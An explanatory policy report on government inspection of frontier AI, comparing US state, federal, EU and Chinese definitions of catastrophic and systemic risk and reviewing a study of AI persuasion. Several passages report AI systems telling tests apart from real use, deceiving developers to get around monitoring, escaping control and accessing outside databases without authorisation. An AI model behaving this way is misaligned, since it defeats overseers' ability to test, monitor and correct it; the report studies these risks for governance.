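# Government inspection of frontier AI: what inspectors would do, which harms they would look for, and how national and international bodies could share the work

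## What it means to inspect a frontier AI system

Inspecting a frontier AI system means examining one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the company that built it, or the computers that run it, to check whether a claim is true or a rule is being followed. The inspector may be a government official or an independent expert, and needs either a legal right or permission to look. As of early December 2026, most inspectors still depend on permission. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November, describes US federal policy as largely voluntary. Some states have gone further, and Illinois, for example, will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union's powers are new, and no international body inspects AI.

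Three public bodies come closest to inspecting frontier AI systems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests companies' models before release, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same for the British government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing by these two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

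Definitions of frontier AI differ. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager include highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Benchmark scores can show whether a model meets the first definition, but inspectors have to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous. Lawmakers who prefer the second definition therefore need a proxy for danger to decide whom to inspect, and each law draws the line differently.

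### From training run to update

To build a frontier model, a developer collects and cleans an immense number of examples of text, images and sound, then feeds them to a neural network, a program in which adjustable connections join many simple processing units. When the network makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP.

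During pre-training, developers save copies of the partly trained model, but there is no finished product to test. An inspector can learn more at this stage from the computing facility, by checking how many chips the company has, how it divides them between projects and how well it guards the machines that store the weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at these things partly because a large unannounced training run could account for much of a company's risk. If managers cannot explain how the company used its computing power, they may not fully understand what their staff are doing, or they may be misleading the auditor.

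Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose. In post-training, the developer rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, or trains the model further on chosen examples, alternating this with testing until the results meet its specification. Engineers then add other software around the model, such as tools for browsing the web or running code, and filters that block harmful requests. The model and this software together form an AI system, which may respond differently from the model alone. For example, a model may be able to write an attack program, but a filter may stop nearly every customer from obtaining one. The inspector needs to test both the model and the system, since someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter.

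Developers can also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Outsiders know very little about this internal use, and Brundage and colleagues point out that internal tools can have wider permissions than the public product. Here inspectors would mainly examine the company's controls: who may run the model, which networks it can reach, what the logs record, and which manager can switch it off.

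A developer can release a model by keeping the weights and giving customers access over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, so inspectors who find a danger after release cannot have the model withdrawn. Closed models pose a different problem because their developers keep changing them, for example by fine-tuning the model, connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer hold, which requires someone to keep monitoring the model after the inspection.

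### Evaluation, verification, audit, licensing and inspection

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month, and its engineers have noticed that the model is very good at breaking into computers. Several kinds of check could apply to the model, and people in the field often treat them as the same.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give it a set of real programs and count the security flaws it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Evaluations produce figures like this, but such a figure is not enough to decide whether to release the model, because network defenders want to find the same flaws, and the *Report* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

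Verification is narrower because it tests a single claim. A verifier collects evidence on whether the claim is true, without relying on the developer's word. For example, the developer might say that only thirty employees can reach the servers holding the weights, or that the release version refuses to write attack code. The same method works for a claim by a state.

An audit also covers the organisation that develops the model. Many developers publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing a model above a certain level of hacking skill until its safeguards have passed a test. The auditor would check whether the team ran that test, whether the result reached the person who approves the release, and whether the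 version about to ship is the one the team tested. A company with a weak framework could pass such an audit and still release something dangerous, which is why Brundage and colleagues insist on meaningful standards to audit against.

Under a licensing law, a developer may not release a model (or, in a stricter version, train it) until an agency gives permission, and the agency can use the results of the other checks in its decision. If the evidence is unclear, the developer has to wait, whereas without a licence requirement it could go ahead unless someone found grounds to stop it.

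Inspection can draw on several of these. An inspector of the hacking model could run an evaluation, verify the claim about the servers and read the company's records much as an auditor would. Unlike, say, an academic who probes the public version from home, the inspector has a right or agreed permission to look. Some inspectors would stay on as embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the developer with access close to that of its staff.

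An examiner can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and it could happen in several ways with the hacking model. The release version may behave well while a version with fewer restrictions runs on the company's internal network. An engineer may replace a filter after the test. The model may refuse a direct request to attack a website but carry out the attack in small steps when other software divides up the task. A thief may also steal the weights from a poorly secured server, even if the product itself is well secured. Such a theft is plausible, since at least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

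The paper's remedy is to examine models and systems, computing hardware and company governance together. Some of its many authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which themselves assess AI models, so we should expect them to see a need for more of this work. The argument from the thief and the swapped filter holds up regardless. The drawback is that audits take time. Under the paper's scheme, a limited audit of a single system typically takes a few weeks and a broader one takes months, and the developer in the example wants to release next month.

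### The chain of inspection

An inspection regime can bind the developer of the hacking model only if somebody defines the harm, brings the developer under the rule, gives examiners access, runs the test, reaches a finding and attaches a consequence to it. If a step is missing, inspection can still help, because developers sometimes fix what CAISI or UK AISI finds without being ordered to, but the company decides whether to act.

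How a law defines harm affects which risks it covers. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or very large damage from one incident, and each statute sets its own thresholds. A law that covers only catastrophic risk may not apply to a model that helps petty criminals break into ten thousand small firms, one at a time. Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them, needs separate wording because it can cause harm that no human intended. Misinformation is false or misleading content whatever the intent, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses a different term, harmful manipulation, for using a model to influence people's beliefs or behaviour in a targeted way on a large scale.

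The rule then has to cover the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examine a vetoed California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. This example is relevant because coding is close to the skill at issue in the hacking case. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies, for example those that spend above a certain amount on AI research each year.

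Under voluntary arrangements, inspectors' access depends on the developer. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually show outsiders non-public information under private contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, a power to stop, and statutory powers for model access. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would make frontier companies allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator to enforce the duty, but the plan is not yet law. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee there wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" and suggests that companies which train their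 models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes. That would be close to mutual recognition, an agreement by which one country accepts another's inspection result instead of repeating the inspection.

Examiners who have access to a system still need a test that gives informative results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release. A low score on a hacking test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Examiners have to report how much of the system they could see and which version they tested, so that readers can tell what the finding covers.

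The consequence is the part of an inspection system that governments most often leave weak. In California, companies design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence for them, and the law gives public bodies the task of checking those claims. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's official term for AI in general), including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a bad audit report would carry no legal penalty under it.

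### Where the idea came from

On 22 May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence* on the company's website. They thought it conceivable that AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They wrote that projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would eventually need an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers could deploy a system. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. They had some hope that tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme practicable.

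They also said that systems below the threshold should not need licences or audits. They judged the risks of 2023 systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so OpenAI's own products at the time would have been exempt. They left individual countries to decide what an AI may say.

Other calls for oversight that year were similar. Quartz reported that Altman also wanted a new agency to license the development of large models. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a flow of information to regulators, and perhaps licences. They acknowledged that their white paper had co-authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and called suspicion about those ties healthy. They differed from OpenAI's leaders on scope, since their list of dangerous capabilities includes both persuasive disinformation at scale and the design of chemical weapons.

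Governments also took the broader view, at least in a joint statement. At a summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and disinformation as a risk that frontier AI may amplify. The signatories promised shared research, tools for safety testing and more expertise in government. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities and accepted that national approaches might differ, but they did not create an inspectorate.

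Inspection became an active question in 2026 because hypothetical risks turned into documented events. Models exploited unknown software flaws and, as GovAI recounts, got into outside databases without authorisation. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings. Altman and Elon Musk backed the plan within hours, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026).

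## How laws and proposals define catastrophic risk and cyberattacks

Amodei promised evaluators desks and access badges, but lawmakers disagree about which dangers those evaluators should look for. Some have listed kinds of disaster and set a minimum number of victims, while others have named a skill, such as breaking into computers, without saying how much damage it must be able to cause.

How a law defines catastrophic risk affects what an inspector can later check. In California, a large developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its assessments of that risk when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risk from internal use of its models. None of these duties applies to a danger outside the definition. Auditors in Illinois will face the same limit, because the duties they check also concern catastrophic risk.

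Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, now define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the wording in *California SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act shares California's definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical" to the other two.

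President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House accord followed on 29 September. The EU AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk", which the EU's code of practice makes more specific.

| Regime | Harms it names | How large the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
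| California SB 53 | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading the control of its developer or user | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California; a fall in the value of shares does not count |
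| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Significant impact on the EU market, and able to spread at scale; no figure |
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | No figure |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities only | No level of damage; a classified threshold of capability |
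| White House accord | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that hack or access systems in unintended ways | None |

### The threshold in state law

Under the state definitions, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster of the size given in the table. The model must also play one of the three listed roles in the disaster. The developer's work includes storing the model, so poor protection of the weights can create a catastrophic risk even if the developer never releases the model.

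The laws exclude some dangers that would otherwise qualify. A developer is not responsible for information already available elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). An examiner who tests a model's knowledge of pathogens therefore has to compare its answers with what a library or a search engine would provide. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation, and harm caused by the model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

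The cyberattack clause applies only when the harm is catastrophic and the AI acted without meaningful human oversight. If an AI agent, acting alone, breaks into the control systems of a regional power grid and the blackout kills 60 people, the attack is above the catastrophic threshold. If the agent instead wipes one hospital's records, costing $20 million but hurting no one, the attack is below it. If a foreign army's hackers use the same model against the same grid, approving each step, and 60 people die, the clause read literally does not apply, because people supervised the attack. A court might read it more broadly, since California's legislators listed AI-enabled hacking among their concerns in the law's opening findings.

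Damage may also be harder to count than deaths. The laws cover both tangible and intangible property, which could include data. But much of the cost of a blackout comes from idle factories and closed shops, and it is unclear whether lost business is a loss of property. A developer could argue that an expensive blackout that broke no equipment stayed below $1 billion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explicitly provides that a developer has not caused a catastrophe merely because its product crashes the stock market.

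The events that made inspection an active question in 2026 all seem to fall below the threshold for catastrophic risk. No incident that the leading AI companies had recently disclosed involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November note from the law firm Baker Botts.

The state laws partly make up for this with a second category, the critical safety incident, which developers have to report. Loss of control or theft of the weights qualifies if it injures even one person. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, so developers don't have to report an incident each time their own testers provoke it. An agent that breaks into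 another company and copies its customer database would usually not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer.

Legislators could later lower the threshold for catastrophic risk, but California has not scheduled a review of it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office can recommend any change to the state's act in annual reports from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for similar reports from 2029, in the version that went forward before the governor signed it.

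### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that companies build on those models. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to any of the interests in the table, and the Act sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. Those interests include fundamental rights, so discrimination could be a systemic risk if it met the other conditions.

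This would be hard for a developer to apply without further guidance, so the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, specifies four risks that every signatory must assess. The first three resemble the American list. The fourth, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart in the state laws, the order or the accord. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

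The code's wording on cyber offence would cover the case of the foreign hackers. It includes the risk that a model *enables* large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them much easier for people with little skill, whether a person or the model directs the attack. This breadth creates uncertainty, because a company and the EU AI Office can disagree in good faith about whether an impact is significant. A numerical threshold, such as 50, avoids that disagreement.

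### Federal texts without a death toll

Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" by its advanced cyber capabilities and contains no list of disasters. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process. The order would cover the grid-attacking model in all the examples above, because the test concerns what the model can do. A model that is excellent at helping to design a pathogen could still fall outside it. Developers take part voluntarily, and the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence.

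Outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies. In a separate note on the order, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that officials could widen or narrow their review without public notice or consultation. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published benchmark might show attackers which model to steal. But a developer cannot tell in advance whether its next model will qualify, and has to ask the government.

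The September accord covers more kinds of harm. Its signatories agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The words "areas like" leave the list open, so a company could add nuclear weapons, which the accord does not mention. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The accord sets no minimum level of damage for this, so it would cover both the hospital attack and a break-in that harmed nobody.

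Companies can more easily make a broad promise when nobody can enforce it. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test. Each company can therefore decide what "unintended" means, and a company that gave its AI agents very wide permissions could claim that it intended most of what they did.

### Why cyber came first

The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day and resisted new rules, so its decision to review models was a change of course. An analysis on Mondaq attributes the change to the emergence of new frontier models. Rocco, in *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, writes more specifically that the order came in the wake of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had raised concerns about cybersecurity. Rocco was writing for Americans for Responsible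 Innovation, an advocacy group that welcomed the order, but the order's contents fit this explanation, since most of its instructions concern the defence of computer systems.

A government can also benefit from early access to a model with cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. If a new model can find flaws in a water utility's software, officials can use it to find them before criminals do. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find and validate such flaws and distribute patches, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain the tools. Early access to a model that is good at biology would also help defenders, but much more slowly, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than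 a software patch.

It probably helped that the government already had agencies with staff who understand computer attacks, including the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It probably also helped that testers can let a model attack a dummy network and see whether it gets in, whereas they can't release a pathogen to find out whether the model's instructions work.

The IAPS, a think tank, sees the order as a foundation for dealing with frontier capabilities more generally. For biological risks, officials could reuse the classified tests and access agreements, but they would first have to change the order's designation test, which currently depends only on cyber capability.

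### Four tests for including a harm

Laws and proposals, and the arguments around them, suggest four tests for deciding which harms justify rules on the model itself rather than on the people who use it: how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether testers can measure the danger in the model before use, and whether existing law already deals with it. No single law sets out a complete method for making this decision.

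The state laws define catastrophic risk mainly by its severity, as does a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. As Baker Botts describes the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk above the same thresholds of $1 billion or 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which California includes. The bill would bind Anthropic, so the company has an interest in limiting the grounds for blocking a model, although a narrow list also protects developers from officials who dislike a model for political reasons.

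The EU code addresses irreversibility by treating difficulty in reversing a harm as one sign of systemic risk. Executive Order 14409 depends on measurement, since officials could not designate a model without testing its skill. The existing-law test appears in a post by Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their research spending. He argues in the post, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes, that different levels of government should share AI policy. In his view, cities can license robotaxis, for example, but developing frontier models is interstate commerce and needs a federal law.

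A biological weapon passes these tests most clearly. A contagious pathogen could kill far more than 50 people, and nobody could recall it after release. Making such weapons is already a crime, but punishing someone after an epidemic does little good, and some attackers do not expect to survive. The danger from a model is difficult to measure. Testers can check whether it gives expert-level advice, but a novice with good advice may still fail in the laboratory, so this check may overstate the danger. Because the harm would be so severe and lasting, it seems reasonable to accept some false alarms in exchange for early warning.

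The attack on the power grid is harder to classify. A brief local outage would not meet the severity test, but a long regional one easily could. The deaths are irreversible, but engineers can usually restore power, although replacing damaged equipment may take months. Testers can measure a model's hacking skill fairly well, but an attack's success also depends on the utility's defenses, which tests of the model don't measure.

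Existing law already applies to people who use AI to break into computers, and Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the laws on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud against them. Prosecution does little against a foreign army that American courts cannot reach. The main reasons to examine the model are therefore that the police cannot deter or arrest some attackers, and that an examination may allow the grid's software to be repaired before an attack.

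Loss of control gives the most uneven result. Its severity could range from an agent accessing the wrong database to a disaster larger than any epidemic, and nobody has good evidence about the upper end. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei sees a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", but this is a personal estimate and covers more than loss of control. The harm would be hard to reverse almost by definition, since people could not readily stop the system. The risk is also hard to measure, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests.

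Existing law is also weakest on loss of control. Criminal law generally requires a person who did something wrong, and nobody may have wanted the attack. The state laws address this by covering model conduct that would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human", so a developer has to assess the risk beforehand. Victims might still sue the developer for negligence, but only after the harm. Loss of control belongs in a model-level regime mainly because no other regime would deal with it, even though inspectors are less able to measure it than the other two harms.

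### Harms below the catastrophic line

Critics of a law that covers only catastrophes can point to people whom AI is harming now, such as qualified applicants whom a lender's model rejects because of their race, or victims of a fraudster who imitates a relative's voice on the phone. Neither harm would meet a threshold of 50 deaths. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and bills, which concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. The federal government once had wider aims too. Biden's 2023 order, available on GovInfo, promised safeguards against fraud, unintended bias, discrimination and infringements on privacy.

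The state laws already name fraud, as theft by false pretence, but their definitions do not specify when linked offences form a single incident. Suppose a model running without supervision tricks 200,000 people out of $10,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each deception falls far below it if counted as a separate incident. A court would have to decide whether to count them together.

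Defenders of the narrow scope reply that other laws already deal with these harms where they occur. ZwillGen (2025) lists state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making. General laws on discrimination and consumer protection also apply. The RAISE Act's duties add to those under other laws, so a company that complies with it can still face a discrimination claim.

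This reply is fairly strong when the harm is discrimination. Whether a lender treats applicants unfairly depends on its data, the score it requires and what its staff do with the result, and a banking regulator can examine all of these. A frontier law would also miss many of the worst cases, because the state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and software that sorts job applications can run on a much smaller model.

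The reply is weaker where it assumes the other laws will survive. Under Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, a Justice Department task force is to contest state AI laws, and states whose AI laws count as "onerous" lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Senate has been less hostile to state laws, voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, so what a person can complain about still depends partly on where they live.

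Regulators who oversee how AI is used may also be unable to find the cause of a problem. If thousands of employers rely on the same biased general-purpose model, each complaint looks like one employer's mistake. An inspector with access to the model could test for the bias, for example by submitting identical applications under different names. Fraud raises a similar difficulty because the fraudsters may be abroad and constantly changing, while the developer of the model they use is easy to find.

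Congress may take up both kinds of harm, though probably not in the same bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on both frontier safety and civil rights, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If only the frontier safety rules passed, they would not give an agency investigating discrimination the right to examine the model.

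## Why most regimes leave misinformation out, and which include it

Like discrimination, misinformation usually falls below the threshold in the state laws on catastrophic risk. A fake video of a candidate can reach millions of voters without injuring anybody, so an auditor in Illinois would have no duty to look for it. In their 2023 proposal, OpenAI's leaders left it to individual countries to decide what an AI may say, and countries have since taken different approaches. China requires companies to test their models' answers on political subjects. The EU covers manipulation, while the United States and Britain have moved away from the subject.

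### What a test before release can measure

People use the word "misinformation" for several problems. A model may make false statements. Someone may use a model to persuade large numbers of people, with true or false claims. False content may also spread on social media, whether a person or a model produced it.

Examiners can test for false statements before release by asking a model a fixed set of questions and marking the answers. This works well when everyone accepts the same answer, as with what time the polls close, but badly for a question like whether a tax cut helped the economy, because whoever writes the answer key has to pick a side. A good score is also weak evidence of what the model will write for a user who instructs it to lie.

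Examiners can measure persuasion without deciding who is right. They ask people for their opinion on an issue, let them talk to the model, and ask again. This takes hundreds or thousands of participants, whereas a question bank takes an afternoon of computer time.

No test before release can measure how far content will spread, because that depends on who posts it, what the platform's ranking software promotes and how many people are looking. The platform has that information, but the model's developer usually doesn't.

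### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers first released the results in June 2026 and have since added a follow-up survey. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work and employs several of them.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

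The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

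The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers made it keep its messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. A limit on message length in the finished product could therefore change the result of an inspector's test.

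The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when the claims were false. A truthfulness test is therefore a poor substitute for a persuasion test, because a model that states only facts could still be very persuasive.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

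When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. This fading is only partly reassuring for elections, since a campaign can time its messages for the final week.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to an election. The participants were paid volunteers, whereas a voter can close the window after one message. The researchers point out that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. They cite earlier experiments in which AI shifted voters' preferences, and reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange texts with voters. But an experiment measures the effect of one conversation, and estimating the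 effect on an election would also require knowing how many such conversations took place and with whom.

### China's content assessment

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. The measures don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, although it could be as dangerous as a public one.

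TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, explained how to do the assessment. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces it in English. TC260-003 became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks. One is "dissemination of false and harmful information". Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, discrimination, and infringing copyright.

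The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, the provider samples its content and may not use the source if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider then filters what it has collected.

Next, the provider compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It updates the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. The assessor, who may be the provider itself or an outside body, then draws samples and applies these pass marks:

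| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
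| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all. The questions the model must answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

After launch, the provider monitors what users type and suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It repeats the assessment after an important update. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's data. Readers can use a label to learn where a picture came from, but not to judge whether it is misleading.

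The question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, but only 50 need to cover false and harmful information. If a bank just meets both minimums, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those questions. A model could fail all of them and still reach 90% if it did well on the rest.

The standard also shows why critics doubt that a government can judge truth neutrally. Providers must bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and mainstream perception can be wrong. An accurate account of a government failure could count as harming the national image. The Chinese regime shows that officials who are willing to decide what a model may say can inspect content cheaply and at scale.

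It is less clear how strictly they apply the rules. According to an introduction to the English translation, the stricter measures may not be enforceable, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

### Manipulation in the European Union

The EU divides the problem between laws on models and laws on platforms. Under the laws on models, developers who follow the code of practice must assess the risk of harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they estimate how likely and severe the risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. Because the risk is large-scale influence, a developer doesn't have to check whether every answer is true.

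Developers still need to work out how to test for this. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, discussions under the code have focused on how to build realistic scenarios for chatbots, other companies' apps and AI agents. The choice of scenario affects the result, as the experiment with shorter messages showed. A developer that tested only brief exchanges could honestly report a much lower risk than one that tested long conversations.

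The AI Act also bans some manipulative uses of AI, whether or not anyone intended to manipulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a high threshold for the ban, with some highly subjective elements, so the ban will probably catch only flagrant cases.

A different law, the Digital Services Act, covers the spread of content. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. The EU's code on disinformation has become a code of conduct under this law. Its signatories include fact-checkers, campaign groups and technology companies such as Adobe, according to disinfocode.eu. Auditors check whether a platform has kept the commitments it made under the code.

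This division makes sense because platforms have the data on how content spreads. But it can leave a gap when a chatbot persuades people in private conversations, since no post appears on a platform and no other user can flag it. The code of practice would cover the model behind such a chatbot if the developer's tests resemble what the chatbot does.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment protects most speech from government restriction, including many deliberate lies. Several states have nevertheless passed laws against political deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), and federal judges have blocked some of these laws.

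California's AB 2839 covered deceptive media likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law singled out speech by subject and punished fakes that hurt a candidate while allowing fakes that helped one. The state therefore had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive method, and it failed.

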